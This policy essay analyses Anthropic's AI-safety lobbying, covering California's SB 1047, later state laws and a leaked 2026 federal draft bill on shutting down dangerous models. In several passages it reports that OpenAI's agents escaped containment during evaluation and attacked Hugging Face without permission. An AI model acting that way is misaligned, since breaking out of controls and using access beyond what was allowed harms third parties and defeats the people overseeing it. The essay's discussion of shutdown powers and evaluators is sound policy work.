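A person can be very afraid of something and still think their own restraint would change little. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian parliamentarians that company heads are desperate for something to defuse the race but generally don't believe it's possible, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Goedecke describes a stronger version of this reasoning, in which many AI researchers expect the first lab with self-improving AI to be able to stop all the others, so they feel obliged to get there before somebody worse does.

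Beliefs like these explain why Anthropic builds AI and why it won't accept full limits alone, which is McGarry's complaint. They explain its policy requests less well, because a federal law would bind every American developer at once, leaving only foreign rivals to worry about. Anthropic's defenders say it fears losing influence in Washington, which explains the requests better. But Amodei asked for a blocking power in June 2026, when by his own account it was at or beyond the edge of what politicians would consider.

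Disagreement inside the company could also produce a mild request, since policy staff, lawyers and founders all have a say and estimate the risk differently. But if Samuel Marks is right that more senior staff worry more, the most worried people also have the final word, so disagreement can't explain much.

The remaining explanation is money, which doesn't require anyone to be lying. In a post quoted by The Daily Wire, Marks attributed the decision to keep building partly to "commercial incentives" and partly to the belief in a race with less responsible developers. An executive who fears catastrophe can still prefer the cheapest of several defensible laws and find the arguments for it persuasive. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* is among the many columns that go further and claim that the warnings serve to keep out competitors.

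These explanations predict different things about what Anthropic's people would say in private and what they would give up.

| Why the requests were modest | What they would say in private | What they would give up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They don't believe the warnings | Calmer things than in public | Little, and mostly under outside pressure |
| They think acting alone changes little | Equally alarmed things, with more resignation | Little alone, but they would back rules that bind everyone |
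| They fear losing influence | That they want stricter laws than they ask for | A good deal, where it doesn't offend politicians |
| They disagree with each other | Different things from one person to the next | More in some teams than in others |
| They are worried and have money at stake | Alarmed things, with reasons why cheap rules are enough | A good deal, until it threatens the company's lead |

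Coxon's statement on leaving is the most direct evidence about private talk. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports his claim that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press but express fear to him privately. Axios reporters had also spent months talking to dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI and found them increasingly spooked. Coxon named nobody and had been at Anthropic for only about five months, but Marks and Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, publicly backed him. Hubinger added that he thought the risk from present models was low, and that he feared a superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. This is strong evidence that the company is not calm in private. It is weaker evidence about whether the company wants stricter laws, for which the draft bill that leaked in October is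 more useful.

Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, also from October, is harder to interpret. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies going public commonly list every risk they can think of, so that sentence alone proves little. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, and thought the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. If the warnings were sales talk, it would be odd to tone them down in a share offering. He also reads the filing as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, which is what Hubinger fears. Sincere worry combined with a large financial stake explains this better than disbelief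 in the danger does.

The sales-talk theory also fits poorly with what executives at other AI companies say. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* collects statements from executives with at least as much AI to sell, and most of them play down the risk of extinction. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, though by September 2026 he had indicated support for Amodei's slowdown. Goedecke traces the extinction argument to papers that Eliezer Yudkowsky was publishing by 2008, long before Anthropic had anything to sell. This history shows that the belief is old and common among the people Anthropic hires, but not that any particular executive holds it.

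Sacrifices are better evidence than words, because someone who didn't believe the warnings would have less reason to make sacrifices. Amodei's list of revenue and lead given up, and the delay of at least six weeks to the next model's training, both count in his favor, though a company about to sell shares might do the same for its reputation. The company's response to a strict law that looked likely to pass would be a clearer test. It would back the law if it had asked for little only because it feared losing influence, but would find faults in it if it were protecting its lead.

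## Whether waiting for evidence and votes was justified: SB 1047 and the laws that followed

Anthropic has twice had to respond to a strict AI bill that had a real chance of becoming law. In 2024 it asked California's lawmakers to remove large parts of SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed. In 2026 it backed a Massachusetts bill that OpenAI and Google opposed. Amodei defends Anthropic's modest requests by saying that strict early rules would probably have missed the real dangers, and that nothing much stronger than disclosure seemed possible at the time. These two bills, and the milder state laws that came between them, are the best evidence on both claims.

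### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, in the California Legislature in February 2024. The bill initially covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and cost more than $100 million in computing power. Someone who gave a covered model further training came under the bill only after spending more than $10 million on that training.

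Wiener wanted to prevent what the bill called critical harms. These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model acting with little human oversight. In the form the legislature finally passed, a developer had to:

- protect the model against theft before starting to train it, and be able to shut it down promptly and completely
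- write and publish a safety and security protocol, a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it
- test the model for dangerous abilities, and neither release it nor put it to use (except for training and evaluation) if that created an unreasonable risk of a critical harm
- report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026

An earlier version had audits starting in 2028, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control, so a company that had given away a model's weights did not have to switch off other people's copies.

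California's attorney general would have enforced the law. If a violation caused death, injury or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could have fined the developer up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and then $30 million. The attorney general could also have asked a court for an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, before any harm occurred.

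SB 1047 therefore went well beyond light-touch regulation. It would not have required officials to approve models in advance, but it would have forbidden some releases and allowed a judge to stop a release.

### Anthropic's letters of July and August 2024

On 23 July 2024 Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly's Appropriations Committee, that it "does not support SB 1047 in its current form". It thought the bill's aims were worthy and that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks on their own. It wanted lawmakers to keep what it called the safety core: companies should have safety plans, be honest about them and have a reason to make them work.

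Anthropic's main objection to SB 1047 was to pre-harm enforcement, or penalties for unsafe conduct before any harm has happened. As then drafted, the bill required a developer to test a model well enough to give a "reasonable assurance" that it would not cause a catastrophe, and the state could sue a developer that fell short. Anthropic thought nobody yet knew enough to enforce that standard. Its own Responsible Scaling Policy was less than a year old, and the company had found many ambiguities in it when first applying it to a product launch. Anthropic saw a substantial risk that state agencies would be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe.

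Anthropic cited Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony to support its view that dangerous abilities were coming soon. It didn't mention the remedy he had recommended there, which was to require models to pass tests before release.

Anthropic proposed deterrence in place of pre-harm enforcement. A company would have to publish a safety plan, but the state would not prescribe its contents. The state could act before a disaster only if a company failed to write, publish or carry out its plan, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. If a catastrophe happened, a court would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care, and the company could share liability even if a terrorist had misused its model.

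Anthropic also wanted lawmakers to:

- abolish the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would have written safety guidance
- extend the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days
- remove whistleblower duties that covered contractors, and limit the rest to false statements and breaches of the safety plan
- stop courts from ordering a company to delete a model, and let them order it to lock up a few secure copies instead
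- drop requirements about cloud customers and prices that it considered irrelevant

Anthropic promised to support SB 1047 if lawmakers made all the changes it requested, and said it "may or may not" do so if they made only some.

Deterrence is a reasonable answer to a $500 million accident but a poor one to the disasters Amodei describes. If a plague killed 10 million people and a court valued each life at $10 million, the damages would come to $100 trillion. Investors valued Anthropic at about $18 billion in early 2024, so the company's entire value would cover less than 0.02 percent of the damages. After human extinction, no lawsuit would be possible. Anthropic's leaders would have other strong reasons to avoid causing such disasters, but those reasons don't depend on the law.

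Lawmakers made about half of the changes Anthropic requested. They removed the proposed Frontier Model Division, narrowed enforcement before harm occurs, and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024).

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) sent Newsom a second letter, which Amodei signed. He called the new bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original", and judged that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs". He added, "However, we are not certain of this". He listed what he saw as the benefits:

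- Companies would have to be honest with the public about their safety plans.
- The bill made clear that a developer could share responsibility for foreseeable misuse of its model, and tied that responsibility to the quality of its plan.
- Companies would have more reason to invest in the science of reducing risk.

He still had reservations. The Government Operations Agency, which had inherited some of the abolished division's powers, could issue binding requirements for auditors, and he worried that vague wording might shift audits away from the most important safety issues. The attorney general could still seek an injunction before any harm occurred, and the bill kept the 72-hour deadline and the broad whistleblower protections. But he thought the law's burdens would probably be manageable if officials used good judgment, and that companies like his could comply.

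Anthropic's position on SB 1047 changed between July and August. In July it declined to support the bill as written but offered its support in return for changes. In August it was mildly in favor, but Amodei did not ask Newsom to sign or veto the bill. It is therefore wrong to say that Anthropic supported the bill, and any claim that it opposed the bill needs a date.

In the August letter, Amodei also estimated that serious misuse of AI might begin in one to three years, and that detailed, prescriptive rules might make sense in two to three years. In June 2026, a little less than two years later, he asked for binding tests, which was close to the plan he had given Newsom. But by his own estimates, serious misuse could have begun in August 2025, a year before the earliest date he thought anyone would be ready to write the rules.

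### The veto

The bill's other critics in business and Congress were mostly harsher than Anthropic. Google and Meta had sent Wiener letters of concern, and OpenAI wanted regulation left to the federal government, as ThePrint reported. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) told the Assembly's speaker on 19 August that the amended bill still had "substantial problems". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, called the bill's requirements "premature" and asked for a veto (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). But Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building frontier models, said California should probably pass it.

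Both houses passed SB 1047 in late August, by about three to one. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a company was using a model in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence about where AI was heading. He agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

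Anthropic had mainly worried that SB 1047's rules would be too rigid for the big developers. Newsom's first complaint was nearly the opposite, that the rules left other developers out.

These events count against the claim that strong rules couldn't pass. The state Senate voted 32 to 1 in May for a stricter version than the one that reached Newsom. Early votes like that are weak evidence, because senators expect a bill to change, but the final votes weren't close either. Newsom signs more than four in five of the bills that reach him. The case for modest requests relies on an invented comparison in which a strict law was the better bet once its chance of passing exceeded 10 percent. A bill that has reached the governor should have a better chance than that, even with a good part of the industry lobbying against it.

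Still, SB 1047 needed Newsom's approval, since California's legislature hasn't overridden a veto in more than forty years. Nobody knows whether he would have signed if Anthropic had asked him to. He had heard from many opponents, and his stated reasons for the veto had little to do with the points Anthropic raised. The company's half-hearted endorsement probably didn't decide the matter, but Anthropic missed a chance to find out whether a clear request would have changed his decision.

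Amodei's claim is stronger when applied to Congress. In 2024 no comparable bill was close to passing there, and Amodei told Newsom that he doubted Congress would act in time, which was a reason to back a state law.

### Whether SB 1047 would have missed the real dangers

A later analysis by the California State Assembly quotes a warning that measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. The events of 2026 allow a rough check on whether the mistake would have been enacting SB 1047 or waiting.

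SB 1047's list of dangers has held up well. Besides the biological weapons Amodei had stressed in 2023, it covered cyberattacks and models acting with little human oversight, which were the first dangers to arrive. The bill didn't tell companies which tests to run, so its rules wouldn't have become obsolete when the threat changed. Amodei noted that it left the details of the safety plans to the companies.

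SB 1047's definition of a safety incident might have worked better than Anthropic's June 2026 proposal. According to Inside Global Tech's summary of the bill, safety incidents included the escape of a model's weights, "critical failures of technical or administrative controls", and a model acting on its own in ways its user hadn't requested. OpenAI's agents did the last of these when they broke into Hugging Face in July. An incident also had to make a critical harm demonstrably more likely, which OpenAI might have disputed because the damage was small. But the case for reporting the attack would have been stronger than under Anthropic's proposal.

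A report wouldn't have prevented the attack, because the 72 hours would have started only when OpenAI learned what its agents had done. The ban on dangerous use wouldn't have helped either, because it exempted evaluation, and OpenAI was evaluating its agents when they escaped. Here an early law would have failed to cover a real danger, much as Amodei feared, because in 2024 most lawmakers thought of testing as a safeguard, not a source of accidents.

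The audits are harder to judge. An auditor in early 2026 might have asked how OpenAI kept its test agents from reaching the internet, or spent the time checking paperwork, as Anthropic feared. Rif Saurous of METR told California senators in autumn 2026 that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the AI companies.

Newsom's objection about smaller models had some basis. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivaled OpenAI's best public reasoning model of the time, and it claimed to have spent under $6 million on the final training run of the model it was built on. But cheap models have mostly come after expensive ones, and Claude Mythos Preview, the model that changed Amodei's mind about cyber risk, came from one of the richest developers. Newsom later signed a law with the same threshold as SB 1047, 10²⁶ operations.

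The misfire claim is right about one important gap but little else. It is stronger against the July 2024 bill, which included a new agency and a stricter standard, than against the bill the legislature passed.

### The laws that passed

In 2025 the main fight was over whether states could regulate AI at all. The House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in May, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from President Trump's policy bill. Governors, attorneys general and state lawmakers had opposed the moratorium, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, and a later attempt to put similar language into a defense bill also failed. Senators had many reasons for their vote, including child safety and musicians' rights, so it wasn't a vote for strict rules on frontier models. But it showed that states had more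 room to regulate AI than Anthropic could have counted on in 2024.

Newsom signed California's SB 53, Wiener's second bill, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It is a disclosure law and includes the 15-day deadline for incident reports that Anthropic had asked for in 2024. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company wrote that technical mandates had "plagued" the previous year's bill, although Amodei had told Newsom in 2024 that the benefits of that bill probably outweighed its costs.

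The penalties shrank too. A violation of SB 53 carries a fine of at most $1 million. Transformer reported that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year by May 2026, so the maximum fine for one violation would equal about eleven minutes of revenue. According to the California State Assembly, lawmakers also replaced a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered with yearly recommendations from a state department, although Anthropic had asked for regulators to be able to update the rules.

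**New York's RAISE Act.** New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025 by large margins. Like SB 1047, it would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Clark wrote on X that month that Anthropic had no position on the bill. He thought some of its definitions were too broad, and that it might impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The final law dropped the ban on deployment and set fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It requires incident reports within 72 hours and creates a state oversight office. By June 2026 Amodei was listing it among the laws Anthropic had helped to pass.

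New York's case looks a lot like California's. In both states legislators were willing to stop dangerous releases, and a governor wasn't.

Illinois's SB 315 goes beyond the California and New York laws by adding annual third-party audits. The auditors check whether a company follows its own safety policy and the disclosure rules, but not whether the policy is any good. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill, while the American Innovators Network, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backs, opposed it. Anthropic was also lobbying in Illinois against an OpenAI-backed bill that would have protected developers from liability for large-scale harm, according to Gizmodo's *The OpenAI-Anthropic Cold War Comes to Illinois*.

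In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate put AI safety rules into a 337-page economic development bill, *Senate No. 3228* (2026). Under an amendment in *Senate No. 3224*, a large developer must hire an outside evaluator within 30 days of publishing each risk report, and at least once every 120 days. The developer must also have a yearly audit like the one in Illinois.

The evaluators would judge the models as well as the company's paperwork. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that they would estimate the potential for a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures at least 50 people or does $1 billion in property damage. Donnie Fowler, who runs state policy at OpenAI, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. He warned that the evaluations would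 slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people from the dangers lawmakers feared.

Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". It also paid for a poll, the MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026), which surveyed 1,264 registered voters in late June and early July. Of these, 51 percent strongly supported rules on catastrophic risk, 24 percent somewhat supported them, and 13 percent opposed them. Anthropic's interest in the result is a reason for some caution, but the margin is wide.

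Anthropic backed this bill even though the evaluations would apply to its own models and its largest American rivals opposed it. That counts against the theory that the company asks for little in order to protect its lead. But the state couldn't use the evaluators' findings to halt development, whereas under SB 1047 a court could have stopped a release. So the bill that Anthropic praised in 2026 as the country's strongest would have done less to stop a dangerous model than the one it had hesitated over in 2024.

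The bill wasn't yet law as winter approached. Boston 25 News' *Mass. ‘Future Booth’ gives residents a direct line to lawmakers* reported that it went to a committee of House and Senate negotiators in September. Governor Maura Healey had left the AI rules out of her own proposal.

### Stepping stones or lost years

Terms.Law (2026) describes Anthropic's strategy as a ratchet, in which each state goes a little further than the last. OpenAI prefers what its policy chief Chris Lehane calls "reverse federalism", in which states converge on one standard until it works like a national law.

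The best evidence for the ratchet is the change in OpenAI's position. In 2024 it opposed a California bill that included yearly outside audits. In 2026, trying to avoid the Massachusetts evaluations, it recommended as a fallback the Illinois law, which requires such audits.

AI legislation has become weaker more than once, though. SB 53 was much weaker than SB 1047, and Hochul's version of the RAISE Act was weaker than the one New York's legislature passed. Laws only began to get stricter again in 2026, and by then Claude Mythos Preview had shown what AI models could do to the security of other people's software. Modest laws may have made stricter ones easier to pass, but so may this evidence, which would have arrived even without SB 53.

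Timing helps a little in telling the two apart. Illinois lawmakers acted in May and the Massachusetts proposal was public by mid-July, both before anyone knew that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack can't explain either one, though Mythos might.

In September 2026 Newsom asked a panel of experts how to strengthen California's AI laws, and on 18 November he published their recommendations. Under the recommendations, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to build its own successors. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers would have to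 report critical incidents within 48 hours and show that they can shut down their models.

Much of this was in the bill he had vetoed.

| Duty in SB 1047 | When it would have started | What happened to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published safety plan | 2025 | In force under SB 53 since January 2026 |
| Yearly outside audit | 2026 | Illinois lawmakers passed a narrower version in May 2026 |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | 2025 | 15 days under SB 53, 72 hours under the RAISE Act; California's experts now recommend 48 |
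| Ability to shut a model down | 2025 | California's experts recommended it in November 2026 |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | 2025 | California's experts recommended it in November 2026 |
| Ban on unreasonably dangerous releases | 2025 | In none of the later laws; California's experts recommend emergency shutdown orders |

People who say that two years were lost are right about the powers to stop a model, because a shutdown duty or an enforceable safety standard can't take effect in California before 2027, at least two years later than under SB 1047. Published plans arrived a year later than they would have under SB 1047, and even that delay matters a great deal to anyone who believes Amodei's timetable for powerful AI.

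The delay did lead to some better proposals. The 2026 recommendations call for limits on AI that builds AI, and for companies to disclose how much computing power they spend on automating their own research. SB 1047 had neither. The experts also want the state to license auditors and to consider assigning them to companies, so that companies can't pick lenient ones. But lawmakers could have added these measures to a law already in force, as they now plan to do with SB 53, so the improvements are a weak argument for having had no law.

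A better argument for waiting is that a strict law in 2024 might have provoked a harsher reaction in Washington. If SB 1047 had been in force in the summer of 2025, the companies it covered would have had much more reason to fight for the moratorium, and the vote might have been closer. This is impossible to check, but the moratorium lost by 98 votes, so the vote could have been much closer without changing the result.

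Some analysts still think the modest approach was correct. *Regulating the Frontier*, which the policy analyst John Bailey wrote for the American Enterprise Institute in October 2026, compares the California, New York and Illinois laws and calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a fair defense of SB 53 but a less persuasive reason for rejecting SB 1047, because the final version of that bill mostly left the details to the companies.

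### What can pass after the 2026 election

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 in the November 2026 elections, and a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Because the question combined the two subjects, some of those voters may have been angry about their electricity bills and had no opinion about engineered plagues. The result still suggests that candidates can no longer ignore AI.

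Passing a federal law remains difficult. A Senate bill would need only four Republican votes to get past a filibuster, but Trump could still veto it, and by the latest House count an override would still need 31 Republican representatives, down from 40. House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus with more than two dozen members, and Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, the main House bill on AI, in ways that her Republican co-author hasn't accepted. A strong bill could probably reach the president's desk now, which wasn't true in 2024 or 2025. To become law, it would need his support or have to be attached to a bill he needs, such as the annual defense bill.

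State governments have changed more. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, their first majority since 2011, and have taken full control of six more state governments. Governors had been the obstacle to strict rules in California and New York. California's incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January and called the experts' recommendations a starting point, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

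This doesn't prove that a stronger law would have passed in 2025, because voters had seen a summer of AI break-ins before they voted. But it weakens the claim that strict rules can't pass now. Under SB 1047, the attorney general would have had to ask a judge to stop a dangerous model. If California adopts its experts' plan, state officials will be able to order a shutdown themselves.

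## Whether the private draft matched the public warnings: the leaked bill of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal law that Anthropic's representatives had been showing to lawmakers. The company confirmed the same day that it was circulating the text, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Unlike the June framework and Amodei's essays, which were for the public, the draft was for a small number of congressional offices, so it is the best record of what Anthropic asked for when it didn't expect a wide audience. The leak came five weeks after Amodei warned that AI agents might soon have the skill to take over the whole internet.

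Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026).

### The route to a judge

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays Politico's account of how the government could stop a model under the draft:

1. Outside evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess a developer and its frontier models. The developer may pay them, as long as the payment doesn't depend on what they find.
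2. An evaluator that finds an "imminent enumerated risk", meaning an immediate danger of a kind on the draft's list, reports it to Commerce within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
3. Commerce decides whether it agrees. It can't stop the model itself, so it asks the federal district court in Washington, D.C., for an order.
4. A judge may order the company to suspend the model.

The model must pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls.

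Mother Jones noted that this list leaves out harms such as AI-powered fraud. Its claim that the government couldn't regulate a model that might kill only a few people goes too far, because the threshold applies to the power to halt a model. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, developers would still have to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents to Commerce.

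No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The draft would also override state and local rules on public risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reports. That would remove most of the requirements in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which Anthropic had supported.

### The rival bill

Congress already had a proposal with many of the same parts, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, traces the act to a nearly 300-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which drew heavy criticism for overriding state laws.

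The table compares Anthropic's draft with the July text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| Clause | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may evaluate | Anyone who registers and certifies their own qualifications | Organizations with a Commerce license |
| Rulemaking | Commerce can't set standards for evaluators or for safe models | Commerce must write minimum requirements within 180 days and review them yearly |
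| Who halts a model | A judge, at Commerce's request | The Commerce Secretary, with court review later |
| Other federal bodies | Can't halt a model | Can't halt a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk |
| State rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Overridden | Overridden |
| State orders to halt a model | Overridden, as critics read the text | Not among the areas overridden |

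Both proposals set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Both make Commerce the gatekeeper for emergency shutdowns, and the FRONTIER Act applies that restriction even to the President. Many of the critics who attacked Anthropic for either feature preferred the FRONTIER Act, which has both. But the FRONTIER Act lists more dangers, including chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and crimes such as murder or extortion that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

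Under the FRONTIER Act, an organization that wants a license to evaluate AI models must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its testing methods for approval. The Commerce Department must revoke the license if models the organization verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the organization had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Licensed evaluators therefore have a strong reason to report inadequate safeguards, but the bill weakens that incentive by protecting them from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed.

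Anthropic's draft has no such license. Charlie Bullock of LawAI wrote that without one, evaluators would compete to offer AI companies "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". He assumed that Anthropic would trust itself to choose well and asked whether it trusted OpenAI to do the same.

**Rulemaking.** The FRONTIER Act lets Commerce write and update rules on what a company's safety plan must contain. But Commerce can only raise, not lower, the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending that decide who is covered, so only Congress could extend the law to smaller companies. Anthropic's draft leaves far more to Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that under the draft Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override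 state laws, so only a new act of Congress could bring stronger rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, told Hashim that a law which displaces state safety rules should at least be able to evolve.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary can suspend a model on a preliminary judgment that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, without a technical assessment. If the danger is too urgent to wait, the Secretary can act before notifying the company. This provisional order lasts up to 45 days, during which courts can hear only claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. The Secretary can then issue a renewable 90-day final order. A judge can overturn a final order if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but the model stays suspended during the case unless the judge decides otherwise.

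Anthropic's draft would nearly reverse this arrangement. The government would have to persuade a judge first, and the model would keep running in the meantime.

### Whether a judge would ever say yes

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, the critic whom Amodei answered on X that month, wrote that parts of the draft made him "viscerally angry". He reads it as requiring Commerce to explain in detail why no alternative to suspension could prevent the catastrophe. Hashim adds that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. Courts often give some weight to an agency's technical findings, but under the draft the department's experts would start with no more weight than the company's. The evaluator's warning would start the process but carry no special weight in court.

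Under the draft, the judge must also consider how a suspension would harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin objected that the draft doesn't mention the harm of leaving the model running.

A rough calculation shows why that omission could matter. At Anthropic's May 2026 revenue, 45 days without sales would cost it nearly $6 billion. A plague that killed 10 million people would cost $100 trillion if each life is valued at $10 million. A judge who weighed both losses should order a 45-day suspension if it removed more than about a 1 in 17,000 chance of the plague. If the total loss to the company, its customers and the public were ten times as large, the threshold would be about 1 in 1,700. Few people would call a danger with those odds imminent, and a judge whose instructions listed only the costs of suspension would have even less reason to act on it.

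Calvin may be overstating the effect of the omission, since Commerce's petition would be about the danger and he describes nothing that would forbid a judge from considering it. But only the company's lawyers could point to a list of harms in the statute.

Speed is also a problem. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days. If an evaluator had finished an assessment on the first morning, the bill's 72-hour reporting deadline would not have passed until the attack was over, and Commerce would still have had to prepare its case for the court after receiving the report. The FRONTIER Act also allows 72 hours to report an imminent risk, but the Secretary could suspend the model as soon as the report arrived.

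Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the court requirement in a reply that Mowshowitz quotes. He compared it to how the government handles urgent workplace and chemical hazards. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, so a court should apply a meaningful standard. But he agreed that the standard can't be so high that nobody uses the power when it's needed. He added that the draft wouldn't replace the government's other national security authorities or its export controls.

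Mowshowitz thinks the workplace comparison counts against the draft. He points out that under the workplace safety law, the government can get a temporary restraining order without telling the employer in advance, so it can stop the danger first and argue about it afterward. He also thinks mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, unlike most workplace accidents, which strengthens the case for stopping first. Because companies choose their own evaluators, he expects those evaluators to be the government's only source of information inside the lab.

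Bullock offered the best argument for Anthropic's approach. He found the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act mainly because it has almost no rulemaking and limits the shutdown power. But he wrote that even someone who takes safety seriously might want to limit those powers, because they are the ones a president who disliked an AI company could most easily abuse. Anthropic has some reason to worry, since the Trump administration forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary shut models down for 45 days on a preliminary judgment that almost no court could review.

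Mowshowitz takes this risk seriously but calls for a formal power to order a model stopped at once, with the company able to challenge the order quickly in court. If the hearing came within a few days, a company might lose a week of sales to a spiteful order, but a justified order would stop the model before the harm spread. This would protect companies from abuse better than the FRONTIER Act and the public better than Anthropic's draft.

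### Thresholds and the lessons of the summer

Cimino said Anthropic had taken its $1 billion and 50-person threshold from existing California law, and that a company's liability for harm wouldn't depend on whether it crossed the threshold. He thought it was probably time to re-evaluate the number.

Mowshowitz replied that such thresholds could now be tested against real cases from the summer. He wrote that the Hugging Face attack would not have triggered anything, because it caused neither $1 billion in damage nor 50 deaths, though any reasonable person would accept that OpenAI should have had to report it. He is probably wrong that the draft would not have required a report. Cimino said it requires companies to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, as OpenAI's agents did. The June framework had no such requirement, so the bill did include this lesson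 from the summer.

He may also be too pessimistic about the threshold for stopping a model, which applies to the *risk* of harm. Commerce could have argued that 700 agents attacking a company without permission posed a foreseeable risk of more than $1 billion in damage, even though they did minimal damage. Amodei himself projected far more than $1 billion in damage from a more capable swarm. Persuading a judge that a loss on that scale was imminent would have been harder.

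Another change since June would let a court halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model as well as its public release. Mowshowitz called this a big improvement that would have been politically impossible before the attack. Hashim credited the draft with good rules on companies' security and ways to handle containment failures and the risks of automated AI research. Bullock liked that it requires evaluators to work with a company continuously and gives them better rules on access to information, but he thought the access clause might violate the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches.

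The whistleblower protections are another advantage over the FRONTIER Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complains in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the House bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

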